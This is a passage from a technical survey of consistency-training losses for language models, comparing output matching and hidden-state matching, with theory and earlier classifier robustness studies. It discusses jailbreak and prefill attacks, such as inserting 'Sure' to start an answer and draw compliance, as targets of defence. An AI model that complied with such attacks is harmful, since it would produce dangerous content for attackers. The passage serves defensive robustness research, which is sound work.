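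Whether to store the targets or recompute them depends on how many tokens the loss covers. In a model with 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes each, the activations for six suffix tokens take about 1.8 megabytes per prompt, while those for a shared question of 500 tokens take about 147 megabytes. With 32 attention heads per layer, the full attention rows for that question would contain 288 million numbers, or 576 megabytes, so recomputing them is more practical. For an answer of 500 tokens, distribution matching with 256 stored tokens per position keeps 128,000 probabilities, while BCT keeps only the 500 tokens.

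BCT also needs the least access to the model. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which accepts prompts and answers. ACT, MLPCT and AttCT need code that can read internal states and backpropagate through them.

| Loss | What it matches | Where | Distance | Data beyond the prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | One sampled clean answer | Answer tokens | Cross-entropy | A clean answer per prompt |
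| DPO | Preference for the clean answer over the perturbed one | Whole answers | Gap between log-ratios | A clean and a perturbed answer per prompt |
| Squared logit loss | Logits | Answer positions | Squared difference | An answer to read and the clean logits |
| Forward KL | Next-token distribution | Answer positions | KL, weighted by clean probabilities | Clean answers and their token probabilities |
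| Reverse KL | Next-token distribution | Answer positions | KL, weighted by the trained model's probabilities | Ideally fresh answers to the perturbed prompts |
| Jensen-Shannon loss | Next-token distribution | Answer positions, or their average | Jensen-Shannon divergence | An answer to read, and labels in some versions |
| Rate matching | How often one behaviour occurs | Whole answers | Difference between rates, as a reward | Many fresh answers per prompt and a classifier |
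| ACT | Residual stream | Shared suffix, all layers | Squared distance | Clean activations, stored or recomputed |
| MLPCT | Expanded MLP activations | Shared tokens, all layers | Cosine distance | Clean activations, stored or recomputed |
| AttCT | Attention weights | Shared tokens, every head | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Clean attention rows, usually recomputed |

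## What each loss guarantees in theory

Matching internal states and matching outputs promise different things, and part of the difference follows from mathematics alone.

### From hidden states to logits, and back

Let $h$ be the final state at the position that predicts the next token, and $W$ the output matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The logits are $z = Wh$, so equal final states give equal logits and equal probabilities. When the states differ,

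$$\|z(x') - z(x)\| \le \|W\|\,\|h(x') - h(x)\|$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. A single token's logit moves by at most the length of its row times the distance between the states. If every row has length 1 or less and the states are 0.1 apart, no logit moves by more than 0.1, and no probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{0.2}$, about 1.2. With rows of length 10, the same distance allows a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. The same representation loss can therefore mean different things in two models. Most models also rescale $h$ just before this step, which preserves equality but can magnify a difference when $h$ is short.

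Identical logits do not guarantee identical representations. For example, a toy model might have a state of two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, with logits $(h_1, 0)$. Two states that differ only in $h_2$ then produce the same logits.

| Clean state | Perturbed state | Squared distance | Forward KL | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 5) | 25 | 0 | A, then A |
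| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 16 | 1.52 | A, then B |
| (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.005 | A, then B |
| (10, 0) | (20, 0) | 100 | 0.0004 | A, then A |

Moving from (2, 0) to (2, 5) gives a representation-matching loss of 25 and an output-matching loss of zero. Moving from (2, 0) to (−2, 0) reverses a confident answer, yet the representation-matching loss is smaller. Output matching correctly gives the larger loss to the change that reverses the answer.

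Neither loss guarantees that the model keeps its answer when the top two answers were nearly tied. Moving the logits of A and B from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0) barely increases either loss, but greedy decoding switches from A to B. The KL is rightly small, because the probability of A falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. A KL of 0.005 therefore allows a shift of up to 5 percentage points per token, so the bound guarantees that the most likely token stays the same only if it leads by more than 10 points.

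Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so $W$ usually has no direction like $h_2$ here, which has no effect on the logits. Equal logits then imply equal final states. But nearly equal probabilities don't imply nearly equal states. For example, once the model is almost certain of A, going from (10, 0) to (20, 0) barely changes the probabilities.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if two models give exactly the same distributions on every input, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided that the representations and output vectors span the whole space. But for any positive KL, however small, there are two models whose outputs are at least that close but whose representations are not related by any linear map. The proof constructs them by rearranging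 the output vectors and then lengthening them, which makes both models almost certain of the same tokens. This shrinks the KL while the representations stay as different as before. The theorem compares two models on the same inputs, whereas consistency training compares original and perturbed inputs. Most consistency training also freezes the output matrix, which rules out this construction. The theorem is a reason not to infer similar representations from a small KL, but it does not imply that training will produce different ones.

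The extra strictness of representation matching may still be useful. In a transformer, attention also passes the state at each position to later positions. A difference in that state could have no effect on the next token but change a later one, and a loss on the next token alone would not penalize it.

### How a hint can bypass the matched tokens

If training drives the ACT loss to exactly zero on the shared suffix, the state at the last prompt token equals the reference model's state on the clean prompt, so the two models have the same distribution over the first answer token.

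The guarantee ends there. When the model predicts the second answer token, it attends to the whole prompt, including the hint, whose states ACT leaves free. Consider one attention head at an answer token, and suppose everything except the hint matches the clean run. If the head puts a share $\alpha$ of its attention on the hint, its output is

$$a(x') = (1-\alpha)\,a(x) + \alpha\,a_{\mathrm{hint}}$$

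where $a(x)$ is the clean output and $a_{\mathrm{hint}}$ is the content the head collects from the hint. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the output moves 2% of the way toward the hint's content. That is a small change, but it passes into every later layer, and other heads and answer tokens can add their own. ACT never trains on answer tokens, so nothing in its loss limits $\alpha$ there.

MLPCT and AttCT guarantee less, even at the matched tokens. MLPCT does not constrain the length of the MLP activations. If the AttCT loss counts attention to the hint, zero loss means that the shared tokens do not attend to the hint, so the trained model gives them the same states with and without it. Those states, and therefore the model's behavior, can still differ from the reference model's, because training could, for example, change the value matrix in the last layer without altering any attention weight.

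### Why text added later gives no signal

Because of the causal mask, tokens before the first change in the prompt have the same states in both prompts. Their initial vectors are the same, so the first layer computes identical states for them, and so does every later layer.

The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the representation loss at these tokens starts at zero. For squared distance, the gradient is also zero, so training on this loss alone changes nothing. If another loss changes the weights, the representation loss becomes positive and pulls the states back toward their original values. Gautam and colleagues used MLPCT in this way alongside BCT, and in their experiment only the runs that included BCT stopped prefill attacks.

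An attack at the end of the user's message is a less extreme case, because the markers that close the user's turn still come after it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that matching only the suffix makes ACT less effective against such jailbreaks, although ACT still reduced them. Output matching doesn't have this limitation, since every answer token comes after the whole prompt.

### Collapse

Without a frozen reference, a model can bring an output loss to zero by answering every prompt identically, or a representation loss to zero by giving every token the same vector. It can lower a squared-distance loss more easily by shrinking its states. Dividing every state by 10 divides the loss by 100, even if the model remains just as sensitive to hints.

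A frozen reference model removes the constant solution as long as its clean answers vary, but stop-gradient alone does not, because a constant model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs still match. For squared distance, the best constant output is the average of the reference states, and the remaining loss is their variance. For forward KL, the best constant output is the average of the reference distributions. If the reference model confidently answers A, B, C and D each on a quarter of the prompts, the best constant output gives each letter 25% and has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.39.

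This protection is weak in jailbreak training. The training set contains harmful requests, and the reference model refuses nearly all of them in clean form, so a model that refuses everything has a very low loss even with a frozen reference. The clean anchor prevents this by adding prompts that call for answers other than refusal. In an ablation in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), a Llama model trained without an anchor complied with none of 250 safe requests.

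### Accuracy and robustness

Research on image classifiers gives a more exact account of what consistency can and cannot improve. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right without perturbation but gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the sum of the two.

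The split into natural error and boundary error works for any list of altered prompts. In the earlier made-up example with four questions, the ordinary model has a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 25%. The model that always answers "A" has a natural error of 75% and a boundary error of 0%. A consistency loss acts on the boundary error and has no term for the natural error.

Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

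$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(X)$ is a score whose sign gives the predicted class, $Y$ is the correct class ($+1$ or $-1$), $X'$ is a perturbed input, and $\phi$ is a smooth substitute for counting errors. Only the first term needs the label. The second compares two outputs of the same classifier, so it is a consistency loss with a search for the worst perturbation. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the second term more influence. In consistency training for language models, the clean anchor replaces the first term and uses the reference model's answer instead of a label. The anchor keeps the natural error near its original level but gives no reason to expect it to fall.

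Zhang and colleagues give an example in which minimizing natural error conflicts with minimizing robust error. The input is a number between 0 and 1, the correct class alternates in bands of width $\epsilon$, and an attacker can move the number by up to $\epsilon$. The most accurate classifier has no natural error, but the attacker can make it misclassify every input. A classifier that always predicts the positive class is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it has the lower robust error.

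This conflict exists because the attacker can move an input into a band where the correct class is different. If a perturbation never changes the right answer, a model that always gives the right answer is both accurate and consistent, so the example gives no reason to expect an unavoidable trade-off for harmless typos or irrelevant hints. Any loss of clean accuracy in those cases would have to come from the limits of the model, its data or its training.

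With more than two classes, TRADES uses the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. *THAT* (2021) objects that classes with almost no probability can make up most of this term, and compares feature vectors instead. Although a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, forward KL gives the unlikely ones very little weight. If they together hold 0.001% of the probability, as in RAISED, and training has changed their probabilities by a factor of $e^{20}$, they add only about 0.0002 to the loss. They would make up most of the loss only after the likely tokens had almost converged.

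### Excessive invariance

A model can also be too consistent. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity-based adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct one, from invariance-based examples, where the model keeps its answer even though the correct one has changed. In one of the paper's examples, changing only 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly robust classifiers still label it 3.

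Researchers tested a digit classifier that provably kept the correct original label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then found changes within that limit that altered the digit people saw. The classifier agreed with human labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated method, and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but it covered changes that should have changed the classifier's label.

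The cause is a mismatch between distance and meaning. A distance measure is aligned with a task if every input with the same correct label is closer to the original than any input with a different label. With a misaligned measure, a small robust region around an input excludes some harmless changes, and a large one includes harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task, because one could use it to classify any new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

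Their definition covers any distance, including those used for text. Changing "maximum" to "minimum" alters two letters and reverses the task, while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. Consistency training on language models usually uses a chosen type of edit instead of a radius, so the risk comes from edits that sometimes change the correct answer. A typo that turns one valid numeral into another is the closest match to the altered 3, and training on such pairs teaches the model to ignore the digit. Hints carry a similar risk, since a user who says "I think the answer is B" may have a good reason.

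Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found this effect in text classifiers. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly replacing words with synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks on BERT fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of attacks using a single antonym rose from 56% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. An antonym does not always change the right answer, so the antonym rates probably overstate the models' errors. But this affects the rates both before and after training, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

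Their remedy pulls a sentence's representation toward that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. A consistency loss only does the pulling. The remedy lowered BERT's antonym figure to about 34% and slightly improved its clean accuracy, but synonym attacks succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 11% after synonym training alone.

Larger models can be too invariant even without this kind of training. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models 50 programming problems with key words swapped, such as "max" for "min". They treated failing the original problem's tests as a sign that the model had adapted to the change, and only 54% of the programs failed them. Some of those failures must have been ordinary mistakes, because the models also failed around 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. The problems come from a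 popular practice site, so the models may have memorised solutions, and the result may not apply to unfamiliar tasks. It is still a reason to test consistency-trained models on edits that should change the answer as well as on edits that should not.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Distribution matching compares next-token probabilities, but users receive whole answers. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions over complete answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between $P$ and $Q$ is a sum:

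$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P} \sum_t \ln \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

For a given partial answer $y_{<t}$, the average of the $t$-th term is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. This is the chain rule behind the per-token sum given earlier, and it is why the partial answers must come from $P$.

The loss can depend heavily on which model generates the partial answers. Suppose a model under attack opens with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" otherwise, while the reference model on the clean prompt opens with "Sure" 1% of the time. After "Sure", the attacked model complies 99% of the time and the reference model 10%. After "Sorry", they behave identically. The reverse KL is 1.61 for the opening and 2.22 for what follows "Sure". With partial answers from the attacked model, the total is $1.61 + 0.5 \times 2.22 = 2.73$. With partial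 answers from the reference model, it is $1.61 + 0.01 \times 2.22 = 1.64$, so the dangerous behaviour after "Sure" adds only about 0.02 to the loss.

If training then corrects only the opening, even the exact divergence falls to 0.02. The model is safe in ordinary use because it rarely begins an answer with "Sure". An attacker who inserts "Sure" at the start of the answer would still get compliance 99% of the time.

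A small average KL per token can also add up to a large total. An average of 0.01 over a 500-token answer gives a total of 5, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound when the total is above 2. For it to guarantee that no behaviour's probability changes by more than 10 percentage points, the total must be at most 0.02, or 0.00004 per token. Actual differences may be much smaller than the bound allows, but a training curve that levels off at 0.01 does not prove that they are.

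For tasks with a short final answer, whole-answer KL is stricter than necessary, because two models can reason in different words and still agree on the result. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* applies the data-processing inequality, which says that extracting the final answer from both texts by the same rule cannot increase the divergence. The paper's own loss is a per-token average, which it treats as a practical substitute for answer-level consistency, without a guarantee.

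### Behaviour away from the training answers

Akhondzadeh and colleagues generalise the "Sure" example. They define the recovery probability $r(x', w)$ as the chance that a model goes on to refuse when given an attacked prompt $x'$ and an answer that already begins with $w$. Their first two propositions concern losses computed along fixed answers.

In Proposition 1, $w$ is a compliant opening that no training answer begins with. Two models can then have exactly the same training loss even though one always recovers after $w$ and the other never does. Their chances of refusing from the start differ by at most the probability of producing $w$. The proof constructs two models that are identical except after $w$, where one always completes a refusal and the other always completes a harmful answer. The loss doesn't depend on the probabilities after $w$, so it is the same for both models.

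BCT on refusals fits this description because its training answers never open with "Sure, here is how". Forward KL on the same fixed answers compares more tokens at each position but covers the same positions.

Proposition 2 shows that adding harmful answers to the training data may not help. Some defences also lower the probability of each token in a recorded harmful answer. Suppose the recorded answer continues "Sure, here" with "is". The penalty is lowest when "is" has zero probability, regardless of which tokens gain that probability. The model could move it to "are" and still comply, or to a word that begins a refusal. The loss is the same in both cases, so the recovery probability can be 0 or 1.

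A third proposition covers training on the model's own answers. If $K(w)$ is the KL divergence between the trained model's continuations of $w$ under attack and the reference model's continuations of $w$ on the clean prompt, then

$$|r_\theta(x', w) - r_{\theta_0}(x, w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

This is Pinsker's inequality applied to the event of refusing. With $K(w) = 0.02$, the two recovery probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. The result helps only if the reference model recovers after $w$. The method also departs from the theory in practice. For example, it averages over tokens instead of summing over them, and it trains only on answers that a judge rates as harmful.

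The first two propositions assume that a model can set its next-token distribution after each partial answer independently of all the others, as a lookup table could. But a neural network computes every distribution with the same weights, so training on one text changes its behaviour on others. If the assumption were literally true, fine-tuning would be useless on new prompts. The propositions therefore establish which behaviour the loss leaves unconstrained, and only experiments can show how a trained network behaves in those cases. In one experiment, a model trained on fixed answers almost always refused at first, but its direct refusals disappeared once the researchers supplied eight tokens of a compliant answer.

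The same gap exists for prompts. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* proves that two models can score equally well on all the training formats and differ completely on a new one. If 10% of test prompts use the new format, the models' overall scores can differ by 10 points. This proof likewise assumes that the available models include two such models.

Independence is an especially poor assumption for representation matching. ACT trains only on the prompt, so under that assumption it would determine only the first answer token. In a real transformer, every answer token attends to the prompt, including the states that ACT has matched. Those states can influence the whole answer, including how the model processes an opening that the attacker wrote, but neither the ACT loss nor the propositions quantify that influence.

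## Early experiments with classifiers

Researchers tried logit matching on image classifiers years before they applied consistency training to chatbots. A classifier produces one vector of logits per input, covering a fixed set of labels, so there are no answer tokens to align.

### Logit pairing for images

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a consistency term to adversarial training. Their largest experiment used ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph $x$ with label $y$, a search found a slightly altered copy $\tilde{x}$ that pushed the classifier toward a chosen wrong class. The classifier then trained on both versions:

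$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \mathrm{CE}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(\tilde{x})\|^2$$

The two cross-entropy terms train the classifier to label both pictures correctly, for example as a cat. The last term also ties the altered picture to the original picture of that cat. Training uses no frozen reference model, but the labels keep the classifier from giving every picture the same answer.

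The attack used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts every pixel to favour the wrong class while keeping the total change within a limit. With that limit set to 16 brightness levels out of 255 and at most 10 steps, adversarial training alone gave 3.9% accuracy under attack. Adding the pairing term raised this to 27.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell to 72%, which Kannan and colleagues considered a small loss for the gain.

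They also compared squared logit distance with KL divergence on MNIST handwritten digits, and logit distance did better than KL in either direction. They suggest two reasons. The gradient of KL can become very small, and KL doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits, whereas fixing that constant may help training. The second reason conflicts with the usual argument for KL, which is that ignoring the constant is an advantage. But the comparison used the same kind of attack as the ImageNet result, and that attack turned out to be too weak.

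### Stronger attacks

Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the released ImageNet model with more steps in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Increasing the number of steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Under attacks of up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the wrong class chosen by the attacker.

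The attack needed more steps than it did on an ordinary network. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, the surface was sometimes bumpier after logit pairing, which makes it harder for gradient steps to reach an image that the network misclassifies. The training slowed the attack but did not remove the errors. Kannan's team acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased models, so the 27.9% and the 0.6% may come from different networks.

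In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) then trained their own models on three datasets. They included clean logit pairing, a method from the original paper that needs less computation and matches the logits of two randomly chosen training images. The two images usually belong to different classes, so this is not consistency training in the usual sense. The strongest attack used more and larger steps and restarted from up to 10,000 random points.

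| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Default attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| | Adversarial training | 99.1% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| | Adversarial training and logit pairing | 98.3% | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial training | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| | Adversarial training and logit pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
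| Tiny ImageNet | Clean logit pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| | Adversarial training | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| | Adversarial training and logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Clean logit pairing gave almost no real protection. Adversarial logit pairing added 1.7 to 4.1 points when half the training images were clean, as in the table. When all the training images were attacked, it changed accuracy under the strongest attack by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so the smaller differences could be noise. Mosbach and colleagues also leave open whether the remaining gain is real robustness or adversarial examples are just harder to find.

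Accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the best attack. A defence that only makes successful attacks hard to find can therefore look as robust as one that eliminates them. Later work on language models uses adaptive attackers for this reason.

Squared distance has a better record on image changes that are not optimised pixel by pixel against the model. *Squared $\ell_2$ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) applies it to logits instead of probabilities because this gives stronger gradients, a reason similar to the first of Kannan's two. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) compares several distances on images with altered texture, rotation or contrast. It recommends squared distance overall, although KL had the highest scores on rotated MNIST digits.

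### Paraphrases in a voice assistant

*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati et al., 2019) extended logit pairing to text. The model had to identify the user's intent in commands about alarms and the weather, and tag details such as times and places. An answer counted as correct only if the intent and every tag were right.

The adversarial test contains only paraphrases that changed the baseline model's predicted intent. The paraphrases were made by translating sentences into Czech or Spanish and back, or by passing them through a noisy autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input imperfectly. People then relabelled the selected paraphrases by hand. This selection deliberately puts the baseline at a disadvantage, so other models may score better partly because they are different models. An ensemble of five separately trained baselines gives a rough estimate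 of this effect.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, average | Accuracy on autoencoder paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.1% | 29.2% | 32.8% |
| Ensemble of five baselines | 88.2% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Clean logit pairing, same labels | 84.9% | 25.3% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, Spanish | 84.7% | 37.2% | 31.7% |
| Data augmentation, Spanish | 86.8% | 39.1% | 37.5% |
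| Data augmentation, Spanish and Czech | 86.4% | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| Augmentation and adversarial pairing, both languages | 83.6% | 41.3% | 32.6% |

Pairing random sentences, as in the image experiments, "performed very poorly", though the paper gives no figures. The clean logit pairing in the table matches different sentences with the same intent and the same types of detail. Even this lowered accuracy on both the clean and the adversarial tests. Einolghozati and colleagues suspect that the pairing stops the model from using weakly correlated features, which are unreliable on their own but still help on average, but they did not test this. They trained the paired model with a lower learning rate and for more epochs than the baseline, which may account for part of the difference.

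Adversarial logit pairing, which trains a model to give a sentence and its paraphrases similar logits, helped. Data augmentation, which adds the paraphrases to the training set with automatically assigned labels, did better with the same translation system and language, and it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.4 for pairing. The gain from pairing did not carry over to the autoencoder paraphrases, where accuracy was about a point below the baseline. Combining both methods gave the best adversarial average, one point above augmentation alone, but lowered clean accuracy by another 2.8 points.

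### Smooth outputs under embedding noise

Other researchers applied consistency losses to much smaller changes and found that clean accuracy often went up. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that were standard for classification at the time. Instead of changing words, they moved the words' input vectors $e$ (the embeddings) by a tiny amount $\delta$ and penalised the resulting change in the output $p$:

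$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(e)\,\|\,p(e+\delta)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(e+\delta)\,\|\,p(e)\big) \Big]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.00001 for each number in the vector, and one gradient step approximated the search. Training still included the ordinary loss on correct labels. SMART has a second term that penalizes the model when its outputs on clean inputs move far from those of a reference model, whose weights are a running average of the model's recent weights. This resembles a clean anchor, except that the reference model changes slowly during training.

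BERT's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a similar task with only about 2,500 training examples. The smoothness term mattered most on MNLI, where accuracy fell to 84.8% without it. On RTE, either term alone produced all or nearly all of the gain, with accuracy at 70.8% without the smoothness term and 71.2% without the other term. Much of the RTE gain therefore probably comes from preventing overfitting in general.

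Such small input shifts almost never change the right answer, so the conflict behind the theoretical trade-off between robustness and accuracy doesn't arise. The penalty mainly keeps a large model from overfitting a small dataset. This helps explain why encouraging smoothness did not reduce accuracy the way image defences did.

Jiang and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote over three rounds to fool earlier models. SMART raised the overall score from 53.7% to 57.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from the third round, where the score rose from 44.4% to 50.3%, while the first-round score fell from 73.8% to 72.4%.

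In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) replaced the search with random noise. Their method, R3F, keeps the symmetric KL but draws $\delta$ from a normal or uniform distribution. It takes about a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART takes at least twice as much. Over 10 runs with RoBERTa, the median accuracy on MNLI was 91.1% with R3F and 90.8% with carefully tuned standard training. But on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, the tuned standard method had a median of 96.9%, higher than that of any of the smoothness methods.

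If random noise works as well as a search, the search is probably unnecessary for clean accuracy. It may still be necessary for defence against attacks, which R3F's experiments don't test.

R3F also affected the hidden states, although its loss compares only outputs. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on SST-2, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on its representations for each of six other tasks. R3F or a close variant gave the best result on every task, ahead of SMART and standard training. Evidently, an output loss can preserve useful information in a model's representations without matching them directly.

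By 2021, none of this work had made text classifiers secure. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) combined 14 kinds of attack into a benchmark called AdvGLUE. Every robust training method they tested had far lower accuracy on it than on clean text. They also found that about 90% of automatically generated attacks changed the meaning of the text or misled human readers, so they filtered the examples by hand. Many earlier robustness evaluations therefore probably counted reasonable answers as errors.

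### Working on the hidden states

Researchers working on representations started from the idea that a robust output needs a robust internal state. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) limits how much information the model's word vectors keep about the input, and ties the sentence vector to words that are informative but hard to attack. This shapes the representation but does not directly match the representations of clean and perturbed inputs.

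Rim, Heo and Choi (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP*, did match states. Their method, ATCL, shifts one word's embedding and compares the last hidden state before the softmax, $h$, with its perturbed version $h'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cont}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h, h')/\tau)}{\sum_{n} \exp(\cos(h, h_n)/\tau)}$$

The vectors $h_n$ are states from elsewhere in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant. The numerator pulls the two versions together, and the denominator pushes unrelated states apart, which also helps prevent collapse. ATCL keeps the ordinary training loss and adds a loss on the perturbed sentence.

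The experiments with ATCL covered language modelling and translation, not classification. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, so lower is better. On the small Penn Treebank dataset, ATCL lowered perplexity from 36.1 to 29.1 with 10 unrelated states per comparison, but with 20 it rose to 36.9. On the much larger WikiText-103, 20 states worked best, lowering perplexity from 22.4 to 20.6. In French-to-English translation, training on perturbed sentences without the contrastive loss did slightly better than any version of ATCL.

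The evidence that ATCL resists attacks is weak. Rim and colleagues perturbed a word, let each model continue the sentence, and reported a few examples in which ATCL's continuation usually made more sense. ATCL's average perplexity was also lower (8.8 against 10.1), but a model can be confident in a wrong continuation.

*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines what ordinary attacks on embeddings do inside BERT, treating the model as an encoder that builds representations and a small output classifier. On HellaSwag and on DREAM, a test of dialogue comprehension, the attacks raised the loss a great deal but moved the encoder's output little more than random noise did, so they had acted mostly on the classifier. Adversarial training lowered BERT's HellaSwag accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%. On MNLI and SST-2, the attacks did disturb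 the encoder's output, and adversarial training raised accuracy by about a point. This pattern suggests that the disturbance caused the gain, but four tasks aren't enough to establish it.

CreAT searches for a perturbation that both raises the loss and makes the encoder's output point in a different direction from its output on the clean input. It then trains the model to give the correct label despite the perturbation. CreAT is not a form of representation matching, because it uses the hidden state only to choose the perturbation and does not train the model to keep that state close to its clean value.

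Across five harder tasks, CreAT raised BERT's average score from 56.3% to 58.3%, while SMART left it at 56.2%. Attacking only the representation raised the score on DREAM from 63.0% to 65.0% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.3% to 83.5%, and the combined attack scored higher on both. On AdvGLUE, extra pretraining with CreAT raised the average score of DeBERTa, a stronger model, from 59.1% to 61.1%, but its RTE score fell from 78.9% to 72.0%.

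Wu and colleagues also list an ANLI score of 58.9% for InfoBERT, compared with the 57.1% that Jiang's team reported for SMART. This is about the closest the early work comes to comparing a representation method with an output method. The scores come from separate training set-ups, so the 1.8-point gap is weak evidence that either method is better.

### From classifiers to text generators

The lesson about weak attacks carries over to chatbots most directly, because it concerns the test rather than the kind of model. The accuracy gains from SMART and R3F are harder to carry over, because both methods rely on correct labels, which most consistency training doesn't use. Their perturbations are also far smaller than any real edit, and shifting a word vector by 0.00001 doesn't produce a vector that corresponds to any actual sentence.

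CreAT's measurements of hidden states come from BERT, which has no causal mask, so a change at the end of a sentence can affect the state at every word. The measurements therefore don't show how far a hint or a jailbreak would move the states that ACT matches.

Aghajanyan's team tested R3F on one generation task, using it to train BART to write summaries. They scored the summaries by word overlap with human-written ones. The score rose from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts but only from 44.2 to 44.4 on news articles. The inputs were clean, so the experiment supports smoothness as a way to improve ordinary fine-tuning but doesn't test whether it helps against typos, hints or attacks.

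Kannan's team had already suggested in 2018 that matching intermediate features might work as well as matching logits. None of these experiments used both methods to train the same model on the same data.

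## Experiments on typos, paraphrases and prompt formats

In *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same language models on the same noisy prompts, once with a consistency loss on the outputs and once with a consistency loss on the hidden states, a comparison missing from the early classifier work. They also tried the simplest alternative, training on the noisy prompts with correct answers and no consistency loss.

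### Both targets on the same data

The training examples came from 25 parts of FLAN, a large collection of language tasks with known answers. Each example had a clean instruction and a noisy copy containing typos, replaced words, random strings or irrelevant phrases. One typo turned "decide" into "decmde", and one irrelevant phrase was "and 1+1=2".

The output loss, CoIPO, compares three prompts for one answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question about a film review is "positive". The model reads that answer after the noisy instruction, after its clean version, and after a clean instruction for an unrelated task. Call the next-token distributions at an answer token $p'$, $p$ and $u$ respectively. The loss, summed over the answer tokens, is

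$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoIPO}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, u)$$

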